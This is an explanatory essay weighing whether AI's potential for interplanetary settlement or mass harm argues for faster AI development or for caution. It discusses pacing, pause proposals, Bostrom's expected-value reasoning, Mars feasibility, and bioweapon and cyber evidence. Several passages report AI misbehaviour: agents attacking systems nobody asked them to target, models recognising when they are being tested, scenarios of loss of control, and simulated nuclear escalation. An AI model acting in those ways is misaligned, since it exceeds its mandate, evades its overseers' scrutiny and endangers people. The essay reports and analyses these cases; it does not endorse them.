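# Should the prospect of AI enabling interplanetary colonisation or mass harm favour rapid development or caution?

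## What is the question, and why do people answer it in opposite ways?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might help people settle other planets, but it might also help kill very large numbers of people. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether these prospects together mean developers should go as fast as they can, stop, or proceed at a controlled speed. The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported slower progress (*Should frontier AI development slow down?*, The Indian Express) and President Donald Trump rejected the idea.

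Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hopes for it already help to fund rockets, because Elon Musk's space company SpaceX used them to attract investors when it sold shares to the public in June 2026. According to Maréchal (2026) in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, a major part of the company's pitch rested on the claim that the technology industry is close to creating superintelligence, which she regards as speculative hype.

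### One capability, two outcomes

In a good outcome, AI systems could do much of the research and engineering for a city on Mars that can feed, repair and populate itself without shipments from Earth. This would be an example of interplanetary settlement, a self-sustaining community elsewhere in the solar system. In a bad outcome, somebody could use AI to engineer a pandemic that kills millions, or millions could die after a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Both are examples of mass harm, which here means deaths or comparable losses in the millions or more, up to and including human extinction. Interstellar settlement, around other stars, would be vastly larger than interplanetary settlement, so arguments that depend on its size do not apply to Mars.

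The same general capability could serve both ends. An AI system that can do research works through existing knowledge, proposes designs, tests them in simulation or by directing a laboratory, and revises the ones that fail. This process could help build a city on Mars by improving life support and greenhouse crops, or help build a weapon by making a virus more transmissible. Scientists have already used AI to engineer new viruses, though ones that pose no threat to humans, as the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out in August 2026. The ability to plan could also serve both ends. Radio signals take between about three and twenty-two minutes to reach Mars, so machines preparing a settlement there would have to run long projects without waiting for instructions, and people would find a system with that skill hard to stop if it pursued the wrong goal. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic,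 one of the leading AI companies, thinks cognition can bring "great good and great ill" in machines much as it does in people (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

The two sides don't necessarily cancel, because the balance depends on how large each outcome is and how much the pace of development changes its probability. These are usually combined by calculating expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faster development raises the chance of a Martian city of one million people from 10% to 20%, and the chance of a pandemic with ten million deaths from 1% to 3%. If one life lived on Mars counts as much as one death avoided, faster development gains an expected 0.10 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 lives and loses an expected 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 200,000. If the technology had the same two uses but raised the pandemic risk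 only to 1.5%, the expected loss would fall to 50,000 and faster development would come out ahead.

A delay might push the founding of a city on Mars from 2060 to 2080, but human extinction in 2035 would prevent it altogether. Settling Mars first would not remove the danger, since the eight billion people on Earth would still be exposed to a pandemic. But delay would also mean that some people die waiting for a cure that faster progress would have brought them.

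### Three answers

People who want AI development to go faster, or at least no slower, are often called accelerationists. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) reports that Trump has called fears of AI destroying the world a "hoax", and that when he complained that a slowdown would play into China's hands, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, answered, "We're not going to let that happen, sir." There are better arguments for speed. James Pethokoukis, an American writer on economic policy, argues in *AI acceleration*, an early 2025 essay in his newsletter Faster, Please!, that a society that develops slowly spends longer among dangers it cannot yet handle, and that a poorer society can afford less protection. He concludes that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg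 proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety", with superintelligence in many hands and invention as its main purpose. *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), an opinion piece in The Blaze, begins with a false alarm from 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of fake news and spam. The model now looks primitive. The piece concedes that "AI poses real risks" but asks for evidence before governments restrict an industry. The strongest case for speed accepts that AI is dangerous but holds that slowing it down, or giving anyone the power to do so, is more dangerous.

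Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the opposite. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. The difficulty is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Engineers do not write a modern system's behaviour line by line, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Automated training sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the system a chosen goal. A much broader coalition supports a conditional ban. The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree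 that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex all signed, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety later put the number of signatories above 50,000. People can accept the Statement without believing the book, and its second condition would let the public refuse superintelligence even if they thought it safe. This answer is a form of pausing, which means stopping some defined part of AI development or deployment for a time. Existing systems could stay on, and Scher and colleagues expect that the pause could last decades.

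A third answer is that the state of safety should set the speed of AI development. Its best-known supporter is Amodei, who in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) asked the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He did so because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. This approach is called pacing, which means limiting the speed of AI progress without stopping it. Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes it as going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slowing down when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions, but he complains that nobody knows how it would work in practice. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted in Asianet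 Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'." Amodei agrees, but he would stop if he ever came to believe that nobody can build AI safely.

### Four disagreements that people confuse

People reach these answers through separate disagreements about the facts, whose lives count, attitudes to risk and what is politically possible. Somebody can be cautious on one of these and favour speed on another, so the answers don't fit on a single scale from bold to timid. The following sections cover each disagreement in turn.

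The factual dispute is partly about how likely disaster is. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is close to certain if AI is built with present methods. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He also thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts the good outcome more than he argues for it. The 2019 warning about GPT-2 concerned fake news, impersonation and spam, so its failure is a reason to examine later warnings closely but only a weak reason to dismiss warnings about mass death.

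People also disagree about how speed affects the danger. Pethokoukis imagines that safe AI is ten steps away, and that society can take those steps in five years or in twenty. Suppose each year on the way carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then about 18% over twenty years and about 5% over five. This is state risk, which builds up with each year spent at a given level of technology. Now suppose that each step also carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, however fast people take it. This is transition risk, the risk of moving to a new technology (some papers call it step risk or step hazard), and over ten steps it comes to just under 10% at either speed. With both kinds of risk combined, the quick route carries a risk of about 14% and the slow route about 26%, so the quick route is safer. But if haste leaves less time for testing and triples the risk of each step to 3%, the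 quick route's total rises to about 30%, and the slow route is safer. Both sides can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about how much haste adds to the risk of each step and how much danger a society faces while it waits.

Whose lives count is a moral question that measurement can't settle. Suppose a million people will live good lives on Mars if settlers found a city there, and will never exist otherwise. On the impersonal view, good lives count equally even if they exist only because of what people choose, so the city is worth a million good lives. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever anyone chooses, count morally. The million then add nothing to the case for founding the city, and the remaining case for rapid AI development rests on what AI could do for people who will exist anyway, above all in medicine.

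The choice of view also changes how much weight to give an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be mass harm but not an existential catastrophe if the world recovered. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls a "world in chains", would be an existential catastrophe even if most people survived it. On the impersonal view, the loss from extinction includes the eight billion people now alive and everyone who would have come after them. The person-affecting view leaves out later people whose existence depends on the choice, so it makes the worst case less bad and the best case less good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued from both views. His writing on future generations made him a leading advocate of reducing existential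 risk, but a recent paper of his that considers only existing people mostly favours haste. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom expresses dismay at that conclusion in *Full speed ahead!*.

Even people who agreed on all of this could treat the gamble differently. Suppose a rescuer can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 200,000. The gamble has twice the expected value, but many rescuers would still refuse it. A similar difference in attitudes to risk may separate Amodei from the advocates of a halt. Scher and colleagues write that a "10% chance of extinction is unacceptable" and note that societies guard strictly against far smaller risks, such as those in the nuclear industry. They also cite Amodei's own estimate of a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization". His range covers more than extinction, so the figures are not strictly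 comparable, but they are close enough that the size of the risk alone does not explain why he builds and they would forbid building. Amodei would reply that the probability is not a fixed roll of "grim cosmic dice" and that careful builders can lower it, which is a factual question. Haggstrom's objection concerns who may accept the gamble. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to the age of 1,000. He cites no survey for this guess.

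Whether a slowdown would be best is a separate question from whether it is politically possible. Scher and colleagues favour a halt under an international agreement but admit that the political will for one does not exist. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, yet no company wants to be the first to slow down. The investor Gene Munster calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by pressing on whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if all held back. Trump's version, which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, is that "whoever wins AI wins". This reasoning can lead people to race, developing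 AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival, even if they wish that nobody had to. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and evidence about China's intentions bears mainly on whether it is feasible. Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. In September 2026 he answered the call for a slowdown with "Dario is right", even though his company was competing at the frontier.

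## How realistic, and how near, are the two prospects?

Even Elon Musk, who has more reason than most people to think that a city on Mars is close, postponed his plans for one in February 2026. He announced that SpaceX would first build "a self-growing city on the Moon", which might take less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for a city on Mars. According to CNN's *Musk clips his Mars settlement ambition, aims for the moon instead* (2026), in May 2025 he was still hoping to land an uncrewed Starship, the company's giant reusable rocket, on Mars in late 2026. Earlier in 2025 he had called the Moon "a distraction". He still expects to start building the Martian city in five to seven years.

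His reason for the change was sound. Ships can leave for Mars only every 26 months, when the planets line up, and the trip takes about six months. They can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days. A team that learns by fixing what fails on each flight therefore gets roughly eighty chances at the Moon for each chance at Mars. AI could shorten the work between flights, but it can't shorten the 26-month wait between chances to launch for Mars.

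### What a city on Mars still needs

Kelly Weinersmith, a behavioural ecologist, and her husband Zach, a cartoonist, examined what a self-sustaining settlement would require in their 2023 book *A City on Mars*. According to Publishers Weekly's review, they argue that "there is no urgent need to settle space" and that overcoming the obstacles will probably take centuries. For five of the main needs, the table separates the parts that are mostly design, analysis or control, where AI could help a great deal, from the parts that people have to try out. This division is a judgement, since nobody has measured how much AI would speed up any of them.

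| Need | What AI could speed up | What waits on physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Engine and heat-shield design, factory automation | Refuelling in orbit, landing heavy ships on Mars, launching them again |
| Closed life support | Models of air, water, crops and waste; constant monitoring | Years of sealed operation with people inside |
| Radiation protection | Shelter design, robots that build shelters | Long-term health of the people who live in them |
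| Human reproduction | Analysis of animal studies | Pregnancy, birth and childhood in Martian gravity |
| Local industry | Prospecting, robot control, factory design | Years of running machines in Martian cold and dust |

Transport has moved fastest. Starship reached orbit for the first time on 28 September 2026 and released a batch of communications satellites, though SpaceX cut the flight short for safety (AP, *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time*, 2026). That met the schedule SpaceX gave investors in June, which was to make a first delivery in the second half of the year. Jones (2026) writes in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* that the rocket still has to demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars.

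Starship burns most of its propellant getting off the Earth, so tanker ships have to refuel it in orbit before it can leave for another planet. In weightlessness, the liquid propellant drifts around the tank instead of settling over the outlet, and because it is extremely cold, it keeps boiling away. SpaceX lists both problems in the prospectus for its share sale, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and says that its lunar and interplanetary goals require orbital refuelling.

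Most of the work of colonising Mars would remain after a first landing. Musk's pay package includes a reward for "a permanent human colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants", according to TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions*. If each ship carried 100 people and SpaceX moved the million over twenty years, it would need about 1,100 passenger ships in each of the roughly nine launch windows, plus cargo ships and the tankers to refuel them all. By its own count, SpaceX made 170 launches in 2025.

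Life support is much further behind. According to Portside, the Martian surface averages −60°C, dust storms can hide the sun for weeks, and the ground is a kind of gravel that is useless for farming. Settlers would have to recycle nearly all their air, water and waste, and Reactor points out that nobody has yet built a closed ecosystem that stays stable for long, even on Earth. The best-known attempt was Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of about three acres in Arizona. According to SFRA Review's *A City on Mars* (2025), the Weinersmiths don't see it as a complete failure and think several larger experiments of the same kind could lay the foundation for settlement, though not in the short or even the medium term.

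AI could monitor such a system minute by minute and predict which crop or microbe is about to fail. But if a trace nutrient takes eight years to run out and nobody has included it in the model, the engineers won't discover the problem until then. These experiments could start on Earth now, without better AI or rockets. Reactor calls their low rank among the funding priorities of many people who want to settle space surprising.

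Establishing whether people can reproduce safely on Mars may take longest. Nobody knows whether a foetus can develop normally in low gravity or whether children would thrive in a settlement, and what doctors know about health in space comes from highly selected astronauts, as The Frumious Consortium (2025) notes. Researchers could use an orbiting laboratory that spins to imitate Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's, and breed several generations of mice there in a year or two. It would still take two or three decades from the first birth to show that people born on Mars grow up healthy and have healthy children.

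Radiation is more of an engineering problem. Before settlers arrived, robots could pile up several metres of Martian gravel for them to live under, but the settlers would then spend most of their lives underground. Jeff Foust's review of *A City on Mars* adds psychology to the book's list of difficulties, and no machine can find out in a week how people would cope with living underground for twenty years.

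AI could make the greatest difference to local industry. A self-sustaining city has to produce metals, glass, plastics, medicines and eventually computer chips, with a tiny fraction of the workforce that makes them on Earth. Capable robots would make up for the shortage of workers. Musk's phrase "self-growing" may refer to something like this, although CNN could not establish what he meant.

How much sooner AI could make a settlement possible depends on how much of the time goes to research and how much to trials. If a settlement needed thirty years of research and design, followed by thirty years of trials that nobody could hurry, AI that did the research ten times as fast would cut the total from sixty years to thirty-three. AI that did it a thousand times as fast would still leave about thirty. Someone who expects superintelligence could fairly reply that it would also find ways to run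 the trials in parallel, or to learn from mice and simulations what people would otherwise have to learn from children. That would help, but an accurate simulation of a human body in Martian gravity depends on measurements that have hardly been made.

Supporters of settlement think the Weinersmiths are too gloomy. *Critique of A City on Mars* (2024), published in the journal of the National Space Society, which promotes settlement, argues that people will eventually settle space because "that's where most of the resources are". This may well be right, but the argument gives no date, and the movement has a poor record of predicting dates. According to Undark (2023), the Mars Society's founding declaration said in the late 1990s that, given the will, the first crews could be on Mars within a decade.

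### What SpaceX expects from AI

SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026, and claims in its prospectus that "AI accelerates SpaceX's mission to make life multiplanetary". The more concrete plan is for AI to pay for the mission, rather than to design its greenhouses and heat shields. SpaceX wants to put data centres into orbit, power them with sunlight and sell the computing, starting as early as 2028. Musk wrote in a statement on the merger, quoted in Fortune (2026), that this would "fund and enable self-growing bases on the Moon, an entire civilization on Mars". City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions* quotes a passage that includes the Moon in the business plan as a place from which to expand AI computing and as a "stepping stone" to Mars.

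So far, money has flowed from SpaceX's other businesses into AI. In 2025 the AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion, while the satellite internet business had an operating profit of $4.4 billion. Capital spending that year was $12.7 billion for AI and $3.8 billion for the space division. AI's share grew in the first three months of 2026, when the figures were $7.7 billion and $1.1 billion. These figures understate spending on rockets, because the company also spent $3.0 billion on research and development for Starship in 2025. Still, on present numbers, slower AI development would hurt the Mars plan mainly by reducing the income SpaceX hopes to earn later, and it might free some money for rockets in the meantime.

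SpaceX warned investors that its projects for orbital computing and for industry on the Moon and beyond "may not achieve commercial viability". Reuters explains that American securities law requires such warnings and that they shield a company from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence that the projects will fail, though Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* treats it as an admission. The company's order of priorities is better evidence about timing. According to Reuters, SpaceX has told investors to expect an uncrewed Moon landing in March 2027 and an attempt at Mars at some later time.

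### Settling other stars

The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away, and a ship carrying couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tons. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) avoid this difficulty by sending very light machines instead. The two researchers, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, were interested in why no aliens seem to have reached us, so they calculated how hard it would be for a civilisation to send machines to every galaxy within its reach. They concluded that six hours of the Sun's output would power the launches.

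Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task a person can perform. An acorn weighs about a gram, lands on unprepared ground, and uses sunlight to grow into an oak that makes more acorns. From this they infer that a replicator, a machine that copies itself using local rock and sunlight, might weigh 30 grams including its AI. Their upper limit is 500 tons, taken from a cautious 1980 design that would need 500 years to copy itself.

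The energy comes from taking Mercury apart and turning it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels turn a third of the sunlight into usable energy, and a tenth of that energy goes into launching material into space, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and making and placing them takes five years. On these figures, the first square kilometre launches enough material in five years to make about 670 square kilometres of collectors, each of which can do the same. Six such rounds would be enough to surround the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's full calculation, where the rounds overlap, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the material is removed in the last four.

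Magnetic guns then fire the probes, which need rockets only to slow down at the other end. The size of the rocket follows from the relativistic rocket equation:

Δv = c · tanh[(u/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the speed the probe must lose, c the speed of light, u the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust, m₀ the mass at launch and m₁ the mass that arrives. A probe that travels at 80% of the speed of light and brakes with nuclear fusion needs a launch mass of about 15 tonnes to deliver 30 grams. Some 760 million galaxies are within reach at that speed, and launching two probes to each takes 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules in total. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. The collectors capture a third of that, and half of the captured energy goes into the probes. At that rate, launching all the probes takes about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

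The answer depends heavily on some of these numbers. With the 500-ton replicator, six hours becomes 11,400 years, which is still short by astronomical standards. Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and the dust between galaxies to be the weakest points. For a probe that uses nuclear fission to brake from half the speed of light, halving the engine's efficiency raises the launch mass from 31 tonnes to about 9,600. A probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light may explode if it hits a speck of dust, so they calculate that about 31 must set out for the most distant galaxies for one to arrive. With ten times as much dust, the same formula gives more than 700 trillion. Both problems are smaller for journeys within our own galaxy, which need much lower speeds, so the case for settling nearby stars is stronger than the case for settling the universe.

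The six hours and the 31 years both start only once somebody has a working replicator and fully automatic mines and factories. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the necessary AI and self-copying machines to be plausible "over the next few millennia", and they stress that it is far easier to show that physics allows a machine than to say when anyone could build it. Superintelligence might shorten that time enormously. Rapid AI progress would matter more for this plan than for settling Mars, because the limits of the human body would delay so little of it.

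But the probes carry no people. Establishing a human community at their destination would require a further invention, such as raising children from stored genetic information or running human minds on computers. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that one gram of diamond could in theory store the brain connections of everyone in Britain, along with roughly all the world's data. The AI in charge would also have to dismantle planets for decades without supervision, so the largest version of settlement depends on solving alignment first.

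### How AI could help to kill millions

Somebody could use AI to kill on purpose, people could lose control of the AI, or AI could help cause a war or a breakdown that nobody wanted. The evidence differs a good deal between these cases.

Deliberate mass killing is difficult. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attack are not known to have killed anyone. Some people fear that AI could supply the skill that such groups lack. In a direct test published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet for laboratory tasks resembling some of the work of making a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. With so few successes, the trial could easily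 have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though chance could explain the differences.

The trial is good evidence that a lack of practical skill still held beginners back in 2025. It is a poor guide to what trained biologists could do with the same help, or to what beginners could do with the more capable models released since.

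AI companies set thresholds, levels of capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the safeguards for its biological threshold to a new model, and OpenAI took a similar step in July. Both acted as a precaution because they could no longer rule out that their models would seriously help someone make a biological weapon, though neither claimed to have shown that its model could take a beginner all the way to one. This is consistent with the result of Hong and colleagues, since a danger too small to detect in a study of 153 people can still be too large for a company to dismiss. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with more than a hundred experts, says it remains difficult to tell how much material obstacles, such as equipment and ingredients, still hold attackers back.

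The evidence of capability is stronger for cyberattacks. According to the same report, an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and both criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in their operations. The report does not conclude whether attackers or defenders will gain more. But a cyberattack would cause mass death less directly than a pandemic. To kill millions, it would probably have to keep power, water or food supplies down for weeks across a large region, and no cyberattack has come close to doing that.

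The attack by OpenAI's swarm of agents killed nobody, and it fell short of a loss of control because people could still stop the agents. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were getting better at working on their own. It also warned that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

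The experts made that judgement before the attack, so it is less reassuring now. To go from an incident like this to mass harm, the system would still need to keep itself running despite determined opposition, obtain money or equipment, and find a way to kill on a huge scale. It might use biological weapons for that last step, and it would be a far more capable attacker than the novices in the trial.

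Of the ways AI could contribute to mass harm, nuclear war requires the fewest new inventions because the weapons already exist. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. AI might make such a war more likely by raising a false alarm, leaving leaders less time to decide, or convincing one side that its rival will soon be able to find and destroy its missiles. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models run imaginary countries through simulated crises. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and their choices had no real consequences. The results are a reason not to hand such decisions to AI, but the experiment did not measure how likely governments are to do so. AI could also help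 prevent a war by improving the analysis of radar and satellite data and so exposing a false alarm.

Breakdown is the vaguest of the dangers. If food distribution, electricity and payments all came to rely on similar AI systems, one fault could disable all three, and people might have forgotten how to run them by hand. The worry is coherent, but it is based on analogy with dependence on other technologies, and there is hardly any direct evidence for it.

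### How much are experts' probabilities worth?

Nobody can calculate the frequency of AI catastrophes from past cases, so people ask experts. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey in autumn 2023, with replies from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. One group's median probability for future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%. Another group, asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI, gave a median answer of 10%.

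The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, since it is only one of the ways the first could happen. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but a few extra words seem to have doubled the answer. Only about 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and skill at building AI systems doesn't guarantee skill at predicting their effects on the world.

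Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists exchanged arguments with superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on earlier questions. The exchange did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.1%.

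The superforecasters' record is a reason to take the lower numbers seriously, but it comes mostly from questions about the next few months or years, and they underestimated AI progress. In the same tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. The specialists' estimate was higher, but also well below 50%.

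These surveys make it hard to call the risk negligible, but they can't be used to distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% risk, and much of the argument about pace depends on that difference. Neither survey included a question about how much slower development would reduce the risk, which matters most here. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may think that going slowly would reduce it to 2%, or that it would make no difference.

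### Which could come first?

Mass harm requires fewer further steps than interplanetary colonisation. A city on Mars would need transport, air and food supplies, human health and reproduction, and industry to work together for decades, whereas a deliberate pandemic would need one sequence of steps to succeed once, using laboratories and airports that already exist. This doesn't make a pandemic likely, because failure at any one step can stop an attack, and governments can add obstacles, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders.

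Mass harm could also come sooner. Musk estimates that a city on Mars will take more than twenty years, the Weinersmiths suggest a timescale of centuries, and Armstrong and Sandberg allow millennia for the machines that could reach other stars. Even the lunar city that Musk wants within ten years would probably depend on Earth long afterwards. By contrast, AI agents have already attacked real systems, and since 2025 developers have been unable to rule out that their models could give serious help with biological weapons. Superintelligence could bring all these dates forward, but it would probably speed up the development of a weapon at least as much as that of a city, because much of the work on a city has to wait for crops to grow, planets to line up and children to become adults.

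The two prospects also differ in how reversible their failures are. If a base on Mars fails, the crew may be able to come home, perhaps after waiting up to 26 months for a launch window, and a later generation can try again. Deaths from a pandemic are permanent, and extinction would leave nobody to try again. Some decisions about AI also become hard to reverse long before anyone dies. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy. Self-copying probes would be the hardest form of settlement to undo, because a design mistake would spread with every copy.

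## If all future lives count, does the prospect of settling space favour speed?

On the impersonal view, it is a loss if a galaxy stays empty when people could have lived good lives there. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) worked out how fast this loss grows while humanity stays on Earth.

Bostrom started with the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than live on Earth today, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lived for a century, or about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, about 3 × 10¹³ lives would begin and end every second, and each second of delay would mean that this many people never exist. Bostrom states the result cautiously, as more than ten trillion lives a second.

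This is his lower estimate, because it assumes biological bodies. If computers could run human minds, one star might power 10⁴² operations a second. A mind might need 10¹⁷ operations a second, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds, and the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. Philosophers disagree about whether such minds would be conscious, but the argument does not depend on including them.

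The argument doesn't require strict utilitarianism. It requires a view on which one person's happiness doesn't count for less because many others are happy, and later lives don't count for less because they are later. Bostrom thinks these conditions can be loosened somewhat. On any such view, an invention that brought settlement forward by a single second would do more good than almost any charity, which seems to make an overwhelming case for speed.

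### Why Bostrom chose safety

Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because humanity might fail to settle anything at all. His reasoning fits a short formula:

Expected value = pV(1 − t/T)

Here p is the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe and goes on to settle the stars, V is the value of doing so without delay, t is the length of the delay, and T is the time for which the stars remain usable. Without a delay, the expected value is pV. A delay that raises the chance of success from p to p + d is worthwhile if

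(p + d)(1 − t/T) > p, which means t < T · d/(p + d)

Because V has dropped out, the choice between going now and going later depends on how much safer the delay makes the attempt and how long the stars will last, however many lives are at stake. With T at a billion years, a delay of up to ten million years (0.01 × 1 billion) is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from 99% to 100%. If the chance rises from 50% to 51%, the limit is nearly twenty million years, so people who are more pessimistic about survival should accept a longer wait for each percentage point.

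The formula treats every year of settlement as equally valuable. If settlers spread out in all directions until the end, the last years would have the most people, and a delay would lose about four times as much value. One percentage point would still be worth a delay of 2.5 million years.

The ten trillion potential lives lost with each second of delay are a tiny share of what humanity stands to lose. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an entry in the effective altruism movement's online encyclopaedia, makes the comparison using an estimate from Paul Christiano, who suggests that delay may destroy about one part in ten billion of the attainable value each year. At that rate, a decade of delay destroys about a billionth of the value, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade reduces the expected value by a thousandth, about a million times as much.

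Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, he later turned this into a rule of thumb for anyone acting out of impersonal concern, called Maxipok.

### Mars is too small for this argument

All these figures depend on interstellar settlement. A Martian city of one million people, each living for a century, would add about 10,000 lives a year. Delaying it forgoes about one potential life every 53 minutes, compared with ten trillion a second for delaying settlement of the supercluster.

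The number of future lives at stake matters when speed has other benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faster AI development would save 100 million people now alive, mostly through better medicine, but would raise the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the expected loss is 80 million lives, which is less than the number saved. Adding one generation of a Martian city of a million people increases the expected loss by only 10,000, so speed is still better. Adding 10²³ people around other stars increases it by 10²¹, making the expected loss about ten trillion times the number saved. The prospect of a larger future population therefore favours caution, because extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a delay would prevent only a small fraction of them.

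Future generations on Earth might be enough to reverse the result. A million more years at today's population would mean about 80 trillion lives, and one percent of that is 800 billion. Someone who finds talk of settling superclusters too fanciful can therefore still reach Bostrom's conclusion, as long as they count people who don't exist yet.

Musk has also argued that settling Mars would insure humanity against a disaster on Earth. In *High risk, low reward*, the Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad accepts that this would work against natural disasters, since an asteroid is very unlikely to hit both planets in quick succession. But he cites Toby Ord's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century, which are one in ten thousand from natural causes and one in six in total. Most of the remaining risk comes from human activity, including engineered pandemics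 and misaligned AI. A ship can carry a virus to Mars, and a few colonists would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Settlements around different stars would be better protected, because even light takes years to travel between them, but Thorstad thinks that kind of safety is many millennia away. Speeding up dangerous AI to reach Mars would therefore add to the risk from human activity to guard against the much smaller natural risk.

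### Waiting has to lower the risk

A delay that leaves the risk unchanged only reduces the number of future lives. If a slowdown handed the lead to less careful developers, it would do further harm by raising the risk.

By the formula, with T at a billion years and p near 1, a two-year delay has to lower the risk by only two in a billion to be worthwhile. If Amodei is even slightly right about what extra time for alignment research could achieve, the impersonal view favours taking it. But the threshold is just as low for speed, so somebody who believes that moving two years faster would lower the risk by one in a million ought to hurry, for the reason Bostrom gives. His argument identifies what to maximise but leaves open whether speed or delay would do so.

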